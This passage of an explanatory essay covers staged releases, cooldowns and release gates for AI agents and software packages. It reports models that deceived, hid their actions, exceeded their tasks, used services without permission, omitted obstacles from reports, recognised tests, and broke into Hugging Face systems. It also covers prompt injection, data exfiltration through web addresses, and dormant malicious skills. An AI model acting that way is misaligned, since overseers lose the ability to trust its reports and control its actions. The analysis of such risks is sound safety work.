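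0.0001 × *e*^(−*T*) + 0.00001 × *T*

The first term falls as the user waits, and the second rises. The best time to install is when another day of waiting would add as much risk as it removes, at *T* = ln(0.0001/0.00001) = ln 10, or about 2.3 days. The table gives the risk per 100,000 users. Its last column assumes that attackers exploit the old version ten times as often, or with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day.

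| Wait | Harmed by the new release | Harmed through the old version | Total | Total if exploitation is ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 day | 3.7 | 1 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| 2.3 days | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 24 |
| 3 days | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| 7 days | 0.01 | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| 14 days | Almost 0 | 14 | 14 | 140 |

At the lower rate of exploitation, waiting 2.3 days cuts the risk by two-thirds compared with installing at once. Waiting three days is almost as good, but waiting two weeks is worse than not waiting. At the higher rate, installing at once is best, because each day on the old version adds at least as much risk as it removes.

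The 1 in 10,000 chance is invented but not absurd. At that rate, an organisation that installed 160 new releases a year would have a 1.6% chance of installing a malicious one, which matches Datadog's figure for npm users. Most organisations probably install far more than 160, so the real chance per release may be lower.

The example also counts both kinds of harm equally. If a malicious release did ten times as much damage as a break-in through the old version, the best wait would rise to 4.6 days.

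Slow detection doesn't necessarily justify a longer wait. If people took ten days on average to find a malicious release instead of one, the best wait at the lower rate of exploitation would be zero, because each day of waiting would remove less risk than it added.

Real detection times also vary more than *e*^(−*T*) implies. Under the formula, fewer than 1 in 1,000 malicious releases would remain undetected after a week, but 2 of Woodruff's 10 attacks lasted at least that long. Suppose a fifth of malicious releases stay hidden for months and the rest follow the formula. The best wait hardly changes, at 2.1 days, but its total risk rises from 3.3 to 5.1 per 100,000. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because the old version would become dangerous before anyone found the hidden attacks.

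#### Why security fixes skip the wait

When a developer publishes a security fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The old version can therefore become more dangerous on the day the fix comes out, which moves a user who is still waiting towards the last column of the table. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, recommends paying special attention to security advisories for this reason.

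Cimpanu warns that cooldowns in package managers can hold back urgent fixes unless the user remembers to skip the wait. Some tools avoid this automatically. Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown and overrides any cooldown in two of the package managers it works with. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the cooldown if the installed version has a security advisory against it.

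Attackers can exploit the exemption. As insanitybit points out, someone who controls a package could report a vulnerability in the old version so that users rush to install the malicious new one. A project could have a person review updates that skip the cooldown, since there should be relatively few of them.

### What an agent's user can delay

Users can delay some parts of an agent much more easily than others. The simplest choice is to put off the whole product. Someone who hasn't signed up for an agent has no old version for attackers to exploit, so by waiting they mainly lose the work the agent could have done.

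People who already use an agent may be able to delay new versions of its app. VS Code, a popular program for writing software, waits two hours before automatically updating an extension, and a company's administrators can lengthen the delay for everyone. But Nesbitt notes that the delay doesn't apply to new installations or manual updates. Extensions from trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, are also exempt. To postpone an update to an OpenAI extension, a user therefore has to change more than the length of the delay.

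Users can also wait before installing a skill, but the code it runs may change later. A study of skill security by Li and colleagues describes an attack that researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. The skill's author publishes a harmless script that uses another package without specifying a version. Weeks later, the author publishes a malicious version of that package, and the script downloads it the next time it runs, without any change to the skill's own files.

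A user who had waited a month and read every line of the skill would have found nothing, because the malicious code didn't exist yet. Li and colleagues note that fixing the version of each package would close this route with almost no added burden. A cooldown on the packages a skill downloads could also help if someone discovers the malicious version quickly.

Connected accounts are easier to control. A person can use an agent for a month without giving it access to email, then connect an account with little in it before connecting the main one. This limits the damage from accidents and attacks, even if nobody else finds problems in the meantime. Users need to know what they are connecting, though. Some Muse users gave the agent access to encrypted messages by allowing it to read their phone's notifications.

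#### Hosted models

Most people use a model that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer controls which model answers each request. The developer can therefore change the model or its instructions without installing anything on the user's device. A cooldown on new packages can't delay such a change, and the user usually can't keep the old version.

Once people use a hosted agent, the developer can include them in a canary release at any time, however cautious they were about adopting it. When OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025, for example, ChatGPT users received the change without updating anything. A customer who had waited a year before signing up would have received it on the same schedule as everyone else.

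Some developers let businesses that build on their models request a dated version, which stays available until the developer retires it. This gives the business time to test a replacement, but other parts of the service can still change. The routing bug at Anthropic made some answers worse without any change to the model's name. A user who wants tighter control can run a downloadable model on their own computer, but then has to install improvements and security fixes without the developer's help.

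Hosting also has a security advantage because every user gets a repair at once, so nobody stays exposed by forgetting to update. Users can't wait out a bad change, but they also avoid the delay that made the old version dangerous in the table.

#### Malicious releases and malicious messages

The package evidence applies best to skills and app updates, because everyone who installs a compromised release receives the same malicious code. Once one person finds it, the registry can remove it for everybody. Prompt injection usually arrives in an email or web page after the user has installed a legitimate agent, and the next attacker can write a different message. Waiting three days to install the agent doesn't protect the user from messages sent after that.

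Waiting can still help against prompt injection if the developer improves the agent's defences. In Anthropic's August 2026 test of Claude in Chrome, the newest models with every safeguard resisted far more attacks than a version with the best defences from nine months earlier.

### Advice to wait, and what it costs

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, such as OpenAI's Atlas, for now. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen logins and company data leaking to AI services. Gartner also worried about accidents, such as an agent booking the wrong flight, and about employees having the agent complete their security training.

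The advice spread beyond Gartner's clients. The data protection office at HKU (2025), the University of Hong Kong, published a summary on December 16.

Gartner said companies could end the block once they could manage the risks adequately. The seven-year rule for drugs at least gives patients a date. A condition can adapt to a fast-changing product, but unless a company decides what evidence would meet the condition, a temporary block may continue indefinitely. Gartner expected some mistakes by agents to remain a concern and said organisations with a low tolerance for risk might need to block these browsers for longer.

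Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 argued that blanket bans rarely last. He favored assessing the AI service behind each browser and adopting the tools gradually under supervision. For example, a company could allow an agent on public websites but block it from payroll. It would get some of the benefits and some experience without exposing its most sensitive data.

There don't seem to be good measurements of what companies lost by following Gartner's advice, but each user can roughly estimate what waiting would cost them. Suppose an agent would save someone $2 worth of time a day, after the cost of the subscription. Waiting six months would cost $360. If the main danger is a mistake or theft that costs $5,000, the wait has to reduce the chance of that loss by at least 7.2 percentage points to pay for itself.

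For an organisation that would save the same amount but could lose $1 million, a reduction of 0.036 points would be enough. Large organisations usually also have more to gain from an agent, so the comparison depends on the task. Waiting makes most sense where an agent would save little time but could do a lot of damage, such as in an account someone uses twice a year to move retirement savings.

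## What happens if everyone waits, or attackers wait too?

Users who wait rely on others to install first. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, calls the people who install a software package on its first day "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". When a release is malicious, they get hacked, someone notices, the registry removes the package, and everyone whose cooldown delayed the install is safe. Paterson accepts that a cooldown modestly helps the person who sets it, but doubts that a whole community can sensibly or fairly depend on cooldowns.

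This objection is partly about fairness and partly a prediction that waiting will work less well as more people do it. Economists were studying a similar problem in the 1990s.

### Watching each other

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, imagine a group of firms, some of which have spotted an opportunity to invest. The more firms that have spotted one, the better the investment is likely to be, but each firm knows only whether it has spotted one itself. A firm with an opportunity can invest now, or wait a period to see how many others invest and then decide.

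Let *V* be a firm's expected profit from investing now. Let *W*(*λ*) be its expected profit from waiting and then investing only if the news is good, where *λ* is the chance that each other firm with an opportunity invests now. *W* rises with *λ*, because the firm learns more when others are readier to invest. Profit that comes a period later is worth only *δ* times as much, with *δ* below 1. If no other firm were going to invest, waiting would teach the firm nothing, so it should go ahead. If all the others were going to invest, it might prefer to watch. When neither choice is clearly better, the firms settle at the value of *λ* that makes the two equally good:

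*V* = *δ* × *W*(*λ*)

Each firm then expects to make *V*, the same as if it couldn't see the others, because what the firms lose by waiting cancels out everything they gain by watching each other.

Adding more firms doesn't solve the problem. Chamley and Gale show that, beyond some point, extra firms only increase the number that wait. A simplified example with an AI agent shows why. (In this example companies learn from the first adopter's results, whereas Chamley and Gale's firms learn only from seeing others invest.)

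Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent is sound and worth $100 to each company, and a 20% chance that it is faulty and costs each company $100. Adopting it without further information is worth $60 on average. If any company adopts it this month, the others will know next month whether it is sound. A company that waited can then adopt only a sound agent, which is worth $80 on average. If a month's delay reduces the value of any gain by 10%, a company has no preference between adopting and waiting when the chance that someone else goes first is one in three:

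0.9 × (⅓ × $80 + ⅔ × $60) = $60

For each company, the chance that at least one other company adopts the agent in the first month is one in three, however many companies there are. With 11 companies, each has about a 4% chance of adopting that month. With 1,001 companies, each has about a 0.04% chance. In both cases, the chance that nobody adopts is roughly two in three.

Chamley and Gale find that investment in a large group stays low for a while and then either surges or collapses. It can collapse even when the opportunity is good, because firms take each other's hesitation as bad news. A sound agent could fail in the same way if its potential customers were all waiting for each other.

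*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models people who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one that may turn out better or worse, and who all see and learn from each other's results. Suppose one more trial of the risky option costs the person who runs it *c*, and the information is worth *b* to each of *N* people. The group benefits if *N* × *b* is greater than *c*, but a selfish person runs the trial only if *b* alone is greater than *c*. If *b* is $1 and *c* is $20, nobody runs the trial, even if 10,000 people would each gain a dollar from it.

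Bolton and Harris also find an opposing effect, which they call encouragement. A pioneer may keep trying the risky option because good results would persuade others to try it too, and the pioneer would then learn from their results. This gives a company some reason to publish the results of its agent pilot. The effect disappears if early users keep their results private.

Real users differ more than the people in these models. Some need a new feature today, and others enjoy trying new things. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, who popularised cooldowns, thinks universal adoption is unrealistic because some people will always want the newest version. *cargo_min_publish_age* (2026), a cooldown design for the Rust programming language's package manager, names slower discovery of problems as the biggest drawback if many people wait. Its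 designers hope users will choose different waits, so that each release spreads gradually.

Users may not choose such varied waits, though. Tanaka and colleagues found that 64% of the general cooldowns in their sample of popular projects were exactly seven days. Of the 75 cooldowns that projects adopted purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a code-checking tool. If most people accept what their tools recommend, one change to a default setting could remove most early users at once.

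### Who finds a malicious release?

Woodruff's main reply to Paterson is that people who wait mostly rely on security companies, which win customers by finding malware quickly. If those companies' scanners find a malicious package before anyone installs it, nobody has to be a victim.

The available accounts suggest that scanners did not find the LiteLLM malware, although Woodruff cited it as an example of their success in a forum thread that carlana opened on Paterson's article. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. A FutureSearch engineer noticed it because a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written malware would have gone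 unnoticed.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that 13 users reported LiteLLM, and that the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads before the registry blocked them after two and a half hours. In a related attack on the telnyx package, reports from trusted reporters triggered an automatic block after 3 hours and 42 minutes, so the trusted reporters weren't faster in these two cases.

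If everyone waited, detection would slow by an amount that depends on how much of it early users do. Suppose scanners and early users together take an average of one day to detect a malicious release. If scanners account for 90% of the detection rate, removing the early users raises the average to 1/0.9 days, or about 1.1. If scanners account for only 10%, it rises to 10 days.

| Scanners' share of detection | Average time if nobody waits | If half the early users wait | If everyone waits | Undetected after a three-day wait by everyone |
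|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 day | 1.05 days | 1.1 days | 7% |
| 50% | 1 day | 1.3 days | 2 days | 22% |
| 10% | 1 day | 1.8 days | 10 days | 74% |

With the usual early users, 5% of malicious releases would remain undetected after three days. If everyone waits three days and the scanner share is 90%, detection is hardly slower and 93% of malicious releases are caught before they have any victims, so the policy looks very good. At a 10% share, about three-quarters of malicious releases are still undetected when the wait ends, and everyone then installs them on the same day.

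In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad doubts that security companies will always find it worthwhile to scan packages, particularly obscure ones that bring little publicity. Others in the discussion replied that new companies would take over if the current ones stopped.

### Malicious skills

Scanners find many of the malicious skills, and ClawHub now checks skills before it publishes them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three of ClawHub's scanners on 67,453 skills. ClawHub's automated review judged 206 of the skills malicious. VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines, had flagged 150 of those, or 73%. But the AI model that made the final judgement also saw the scanners' results, so 73% isn't an independent measure of how many malicious skills VirusTotal catches.

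The three scanners check for different things, and 82% of the skills flagged by any of them were flagged by only one. None fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill.

Scanners catch very different shares of known malicious skills depending on where the skills come from. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that VirusTotal caught 87.9% of 703 malicious skills collected from real marketplaces, but only 21.6% of a larger, mostly generated set. Two accounts had published 81% of the real ones, so a scanner could catch most of them by recognising a few campaigns. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best of five scanners flagged 50 of 91 malicious skills, and VirusTotal flagged none.

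Copies of a known attack are therefore probably close to the 90% case. It is less clear whether a new kind of attack is, because a scanner that misses a skill once will usually miss it again. Waiting helps only if someone improves the scanner or examines the skill in another way. *MalSkills* (2026) shows that researchers can do this without waiting for victims to complain. With a new detection tool and manual review, they found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that already claimed to check for them.

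Early users might not detect many malicious skills. Most ClawHub skills have no comments or stars, and someone whose password a skill has quietly stolen may never trace the theft to that skill. If so, having everyone wait would reduce detection only slightly, because early users were catching little to begin with.

### Accidents that appear only in use

An antivirus engine can't detect an email sent to the wrong Maria, because it looks like any other email. Developers find some accidents in testing, but many depend on combinations of circumstances that nobody thought to test. Early users probably find most of those, which puts accidents near the 10% case or below it.

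The benefit of waiting also depends on how much other people use the agent in the meantime, because problems appear only through use. Suppose early users give an agent 100,000 tasks a week, and a certain accident happens on average once in 100,000 tasks. If a customer waits four weeks, there is a 98% chance that the accident will have happened to someone else first. If nine-tenths of the early users also wait, the chance falls to 33%. If they all wait, the accident first happens after everyone has started using the agent.

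Some early use can happen where mistakes do no harm. The Rust proposal suggests that a project keep its everyday work on older packages while an automated job tests the newest ones. A company could similarly try each new version of an email agent on a dummy mailbox. This would reveal common faults at little risk, but it would catch a mix-up between two contacts called Maria only if someone had thought to include both.

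### Attackers who outlast the wait

A cooldown starts on release day, but an attack may have started much earlier. The security consultant John Strand told ReversingLabs that the attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz spent years building trust before adding malicious code. Tanaka and colleagues describe a long campaign to win over the project's maintainer. By release day, the attacker looked like a trusted contributor.

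The backdoor lasted five weeks and was discovered because a system was running more slowly than expected. Waiting long enough would have protected an individual user, but if everyone had waited, there might have been no slow system to investigate.

Few attackers can spend years preparing, but attackers can also write code that does nothing for its first ten days. No victim can report it during that time, so detection depends entirely on people and programs that inspect the code. If they find dormant code at a rate of 0.9 a day, about 1 such release in 8,000 goes undetected for all ten days, compared with 37% at a rate of 0.1 a day. GitHub acknowledges that its three-day default does little against dormant backdoors, maintainers who sabotage their own packages, or attackers who control the build system.

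Widespread waiting could make quick attacks less profitable and push attackers toward slower ones. That would still be an improvement if every attacker needed years, as in the xz case, because there would be far fewer attacks. But adding a ten-day delay to malicious code is easy, and the skills.sh attackers already waited to attack until people had installed their skills.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls time "a pretty weak proxy" for trust. Sonatype sells a rival product that inspects each release, so it has an interest in the argument, but the criticism is fair. A skill may sit in a marketplace for a year without anyone reading its code, so a user would want to know whether anyone has checked it as well as how long people have had to find a problem.

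### Who bears the early risk?

Woodruff says people who want to go first are free to do so. Paterson replied in carlana's thread that those who happened to install LiteLLM at the wrong moment hadn't knowingly chosen a higher risk. FutureSearch's engineer, for example, had a code editor plug-in that depended on LiteLLM and automatically downloaded the malicious version.

The first users of agents also differ in whether they consented to the risk. The volunteers for Claude in Chrome applied to join and received warnings about the risks, so they gave meaningful consent. People in a canary release may not have consented at all, though choosing them at random at least spreads the risk evenly, whereas volunteers take it on for everyone else.

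For packages, quad proposes that projects take turns, with each release reaching different projects at different times. One commenter objected that people would move themselves to the last group. The developer of a hosted agent could prevent that, because it decides who gets each version, but some users would then go first against their wishes.

Paterson's alternative is an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days before the public can install it. During that time scanners can inspect it and only volunteers can try it. The registry can also notify a package's maintainers that a release is waiting, so they can stop one submitted with a stolen login. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better than individual cooldowns, but thinks it would be harder to introduce, because registries would have to decide which urgent security fixes could skip it.

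#### Paying for early losses

Early users of agents often pay more for access, since Anthropic and OpenAI have tended to release them first on their expensive plans. These users benefit from getting the product sooner, but if one of them loses money to a fault, later users gain most from its discovery.

Van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments with technology include informing the people involved, letting them withdraw, and making any harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensating those harmed. Suppose a fault costs 1 in 100 users $2,000. The losses would total $20,000 in a pilot of 1,000 people and $200 million among 10 million users. If the developer found the fault in the pilot and fixed it, repaying the volunteers in full would cost 0.01% of the losses prevented.

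A promise to cover losses would also reduce the free-riding that Bolton and Harris describe, because volunteers would have less to lose by going first. But the promise might make some volunteers careless, and the developer would have to check for false claims. Compensation also can't make exposed photos private again, so a pilot would still need to exclude sensitive data.

#### People who never chose the agent

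An agent can also harm people who did not choose to use it. If 20,000 volunteers test the email agent Courier and each writes to 50 people, with no two of them writing to the same person, a million outsiders are exposed to its mistakes. Those outsiders can't protect themselves by adopting late. The buyer whom Muse sent to a seller's home could not opt out of the seller's agent, and a friend's agent may still read messages from someone who avoids agents altogether.

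A developer can't realistically get permission from everyone its users might contact. It can make the agent identify itself in its messages, and have a person approve anything that would take up an outsider's time or cost them money. Outsiders arguably have a better claim to compensation than volunteers, since they didn't agree to the risk and may get no benefit.

They also need a way to report problems to the developer. The wrong Maria knows something has gone wrong as soon as she opens the email about someone else's salary, but the person whose agent sent it may never find out.

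## What should be staged, and who decides when an agent's release may widen?

A developer can protect people like the wrong Maria by limiting what an agent may do, as well as how many people have it. Releases of ordinary software mostly widen by adding users. An agent's release can also widen by adding permissions, autonomy or tools, and a developer can expand one of these while keeping the others fixed.

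### Four ways to widen a release

| What widens | Example with Courier | What widening can reveal | What keeping it narrow limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | From 20,000 volunteers to 2 million | Faults in unusual mailboxes | How many people a fault harms |
| Permissions | From reading mail to deleting it | Misuse of the new permission | The worst thing the agent can do |
| Autonomy | From asking before each message to sending alone | Mistakes that users used to stop | How many mistakes take effect |
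| Tools | From email alone to email and a calendar | Faults in how tools work together | How many systems a mistake can reach |

Adding users produces more evidence, but keeping their number small doesn't make each mistake less severe. Limiting the agent's permissions caps the damage per user and also protects against attackers. An agent that can't send email, for example, can't forward confidential messages that way, even if an attacker emails it instructions to do so.

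Suppose Courier picks the wrong recipient once in 10,000 messages and each user needs 20 messages a week. If 1,000 volunteers let it send messages by itself, it misdirects two a week. If 20,000 volunteers let it only write drafts, it makes 40 such mistakes a week. If users catch nine in ten, they still send four. The draft-only release does twice the harm, but it gives the company up to 20 times as many mistakes to study, provided Courier records each time a user changes the recipient.

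Testing an agent on drafts that people review doesn't show what happens once they stop checking, so more autonomy needs its own stage. Anthropic followed roughly this order with Claude in Chrome, which asked before high-risk actions in the pilot and, a year later, could act without asking.

Tools are harder to stage because they interact. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) says that a customer support agent often has 5 to 15 tools. Five tools make 10 possible pairs, and 15 make 105. Adding a sixth tool to the first five creates five new pairs, while adding ten at once creates 95 and makes it hard for the developer to work out which addition caused a problem.

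A new tool can also give attackers a route that didn't exist at any earlier stage. An agent might read private mail and strangers' messages for months without a theft because it can't send data out. If the developer then lets it open web addresses, an attacker may be able to make it send out private data as part of an address. The months without a theft provide no evidence about whether the agent would resist that attack.

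### From frozen candidate to full release

Lonkar sets out a process for deciding whether a changed agent should replace the current one. It would work as follows if Courier's developer wanted to replace version 1 with version 2.

The developer first freezes the candidate's model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Otherwise the version that passes the tests may not be the one that people get. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. Early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing answers. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI believes that some reviewers missed last-minute improvements. If so, their complaints were about an earlier version, and they hadn't tried the changes that the public received.

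#### The offline audit

The next step is an audit on tasks that nobody used to build the candidate. Before seeing any results, the developer writes down the smallest improvement worth having and the largest decline it will accept in other abilities. Lonkar measures improvement against the current version but decline against a fixed older one. Without that fixed reference, five updates could each pass while losing one percentage point, for a total loss of five.

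An AI judge usually scores the tasks, and it may flatter the new version. Lonkar therefore has a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, score a separate sample as well, to estimate the judge's bias. The developer can then be reasonably confident that the true improvement is at least

*d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − *w* − √(8 ln(1/*c*)/*m*)

Here *d* is the average improvement according to the judge on *n* tasks, and *w* is how much the judge overstated the improvement on *m* other tasks. The two square roots allow for sampling error, and *e* and *c* are the accepted chances that each allowance is too small.

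Suppose the judge scores each task from 0 to 1 and rates version 2 0.20 higher than version 1, but the check shows that the judge overstates the improvement by 0.05. With 5,000 tasks in each sample and a 2.5% chance of error for each allowance, the formula gives 0.20 − 0.038 − 0.05 − 0.077, or about 0.035. If the developer requires an improvement of 0.05, the result is inconclusive and version 1 stays. With 20,000 tasks in each sample, the same measurements would give 0.092 and version 2 would pass.

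Lonkar tested the correction in 3,000 simulated campaigns, each with ten candidates, about half of them harmful. When the judge overrated candidates by 0.25, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. The corrected gate accepted no harmful candidates, but with 5,000 tasks in each sample, it also rejected about a third of the good ones. The simulation didn't involve a real agent, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not whether a company could afford all those human judgements.

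A version must meet some requirements whatever its score. Version 2 fails if it can reach files it has no permission to open, even if its drafts are excellent.

#### The bounded canary

A candidate that passes the audit goes to a canary release. Lonkar suggests limiting it by share of requests, users, tools, number of tool calls, kinds of data, or the time and money the agent may spend. For an agent that only summarises documents, a small share of traffic may be enough. For one that changes records, Lonkar recommends requiring approval or using shadow mode, in which the agent chooses actions but doesn't carry them out.

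Shadow mode is very safe, but it works poorly for long tasks. If Courier drafts a meeting proposal but doesn't send it, nobody replies, and the developer never finds out how Courier would have handled a reply.

#### Stop conditions and the person who applies them

A stop condition is most useful when nobody has to interpret it. Suppose the company will accept one misdirected message in 50,000. It could agree in advance to stop the canary if reviewers confirm four misdirected messages among the first 50,000 sent. If the true rate is 1 in 50,000, this rule stops a good version about 2% of the time. If the true rate is five times as high, the rule stops the canary about 73% of the time. Staff can check the count every hour without causing more false alarms, because the limit applies to the running total.

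The company might add a rule that one confirmed leak of medical information ends the canary immediately. It also needs a rule for when there is too little evidence to decide, such as keeping the release at its current size until reviewers have checked enough messages.

Lonkar asks for an explicit authority to stop but doesn't say who should have it. It seems sensible to let more people stop a release than widen it, because a mistaken stop usually delays the release by a few days, while a mistaken expansion may do irreparable harm. The engineer on duty at night should be able to stop Courier without waking the launch manager. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should decide when to widen the release. At Microsoft, a release manager overrode a correct automatic stop because the team behind the faulty update was sure the update wasn't the cause.

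### A support agent at a bank with 100 million customers

Gupta and colleagues describe a system at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, that has several of these parts. Its best-documented agent answers customers who ask where their new card is. AI judges screened variants of the agent offline and ruled out the unpromising ones. Ten went live, each starting with 1% of traffic before moving to larger shares.

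The agent's abilities also expanded. The first variant could only search help articles and pass the customer to a person. Later variants could look up customer data and track deliveries, and eventually the agent could order a replacement card. Every variant was supposed to hand the customer over to a person when it lacked information or confidence.

Customer satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points on the bank's scale, to within 10 points of expert human staff. The share of customers who solved their problem without human help rose by 29 points. Four other agents built the same way also improved satisfaction, though the one for overdue debts remained almost 24 points behind human experts.

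These are good results for the product, but they provide little evidence about how well the small first stages worked. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many faults they caught at 1% of traffic. They also compared against a variant that couldn't do much, so a large part of the gain probably came from the new tools.

The offline tests predicted what happened in use. Variants that failed fewer of them tended to satisfy customers more, and one that had hardly improved offline barely improved satisfaction. But even after tuning, the judges' accuracy against a majority of human analysts ranged from only 73% to 89% on four checks. The lowest figure was for the check on card delivery data, which is central to this agent's job.

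The live measures also have a weakness, because Nubank asks customers for a rating right after the conversation. A customer who is told on Tuesday that the card will arrive on Friday may give a high score, even if the card then doesn't arrive on time. A gate based on those ratings could fail to catch the error, much as OpenAI's user comparisons failed to reveal the harm in GPT-4o's flattery.

Nubank's experience supports freezing the whole agent. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customers' details before answering unless its instructions explicitly told it to. Adding one instruction fixed this. A developer who had treated the new model as a simple upgrade might have skipped the test that found the problem.

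### Why irreversible actions come last

Rollback works on software because the developer keeps a copy of the old version and controls the machines that run it. A sent message is on someone else's computer, and the recipient may have read it. A deleted file can be restored only if another copy survives, as one did for Jason Lemkin on Replit.

Sometimes a developer can compensate for an action without undoing it, by refunding a payment, canceling a booking or sending a correction. Lonkar recommends preparing these remedies before the canary starts and identifying the actions that have none. If an agent tells the wrong person a colleague's salary, for example, an apology doesn't undo the disclosure.

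This suggests an order for Courier's permissions:

1. It reads mail and writes drafts.
2. It makes changes that the user can reverse, such as labelling or archiving a message.
3. It sends messages and deletes mail permanently, with the user's approval each time.
4. It does these things without approval, perhaps only for low-risk messages.

Read access comes first because reading changes nothing, but if Courier has any way to send data out, an attacker may be able to steal whatever it reads. The first stage should therefore also limit what the mailbox contains.

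The number of users doesn't have to grow at every step. Courier might write drafts for 20,000 people, then go back to 1,000 when it gains permission to send. The company will already know from the drafts how often Courier chooses the wrong recipient. Going back to fewer users limits the harm while the company looks for problems that appear only when messages go out.

Developers can also make an action more reversible before they allow an agent to take it. Courier could hold each message for ten minutes and move deleted mail to a folder that it empties after 30 days. These delays help only if someone notices the mistake in time. Ten minutes may be enough to notice a wrong name, but not a wrong figure in an invoice that the customer checks three weeks later.

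Nubank's engineers require every tool to be safe to call twice, because an AI model may repeat an action if it gets an unclear reply. If a customer's agent asks for a replacement card twice, the customer should receive only one. This prevents a duplicate order but can't undo the first.

### OpenAI holds back a model

A release gate protects people only if the company follows it even when that means delaying a launch. Meta released Muse on schedule in September 2026 while its employees were still reporting serious problems. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled a release because of the results of its own tests.

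OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that would have powered ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed higher levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back.

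GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). Citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done and used outside services without asking permission.

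Those faults are especially bad for a staged release, because an agent that misreports its actions makes failures harder to notice, and one that exceeds its task may ignore the limits meant to make the first stage safe.

The decision meant that OpenAI gave up its planned October release and the chance to announce the model at its developer conference the next day. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell. OpenAI also found the problems in internal testing, so the case is good evidence that a failed test can stop a launch, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would halt a rollout that had already reached customers.

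#### What happened afterwards

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra since. It released two cheaper models in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

The successor's record on the two problems is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

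OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one aspect of reporting its work, seven weeks after it held back another model partly because its reporting was worse. The two decisions may be consistent, since leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than hiding an action, and the added instructions help. But the reported reason for the hold was a comparison with an earlier model, without a numerical limit, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

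Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the alignment scores, which were mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's. The new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it behaves better in tests than in use, it could pass a gate it ought to fail. A model is less likely to mistake ordinary work from real users for a test, which is one reason to keep watching for misconduct after it has passed its audit.

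### Staging before the public sees anything

OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety policy defines a model's cyber capabilities as "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

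OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the phased release was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days' head start could help them repair their systems before criminals had the same tool, but it was too short to reveal many rare accidents.

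OpenAI also began monitoring all external use in which Astra operates tools, which can help it notice failures sooner at any scale. Before the launch, it had simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. By the rule of three, a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

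An agent can do harm before any of these public stages. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and hadn't joined a beta test. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models, which OpenAI had never released, played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI also responded by isolating its testing environments more strictly. A developer therefore needs permission limits and a stop condition for its own tests too.

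### Anthropic's three delays

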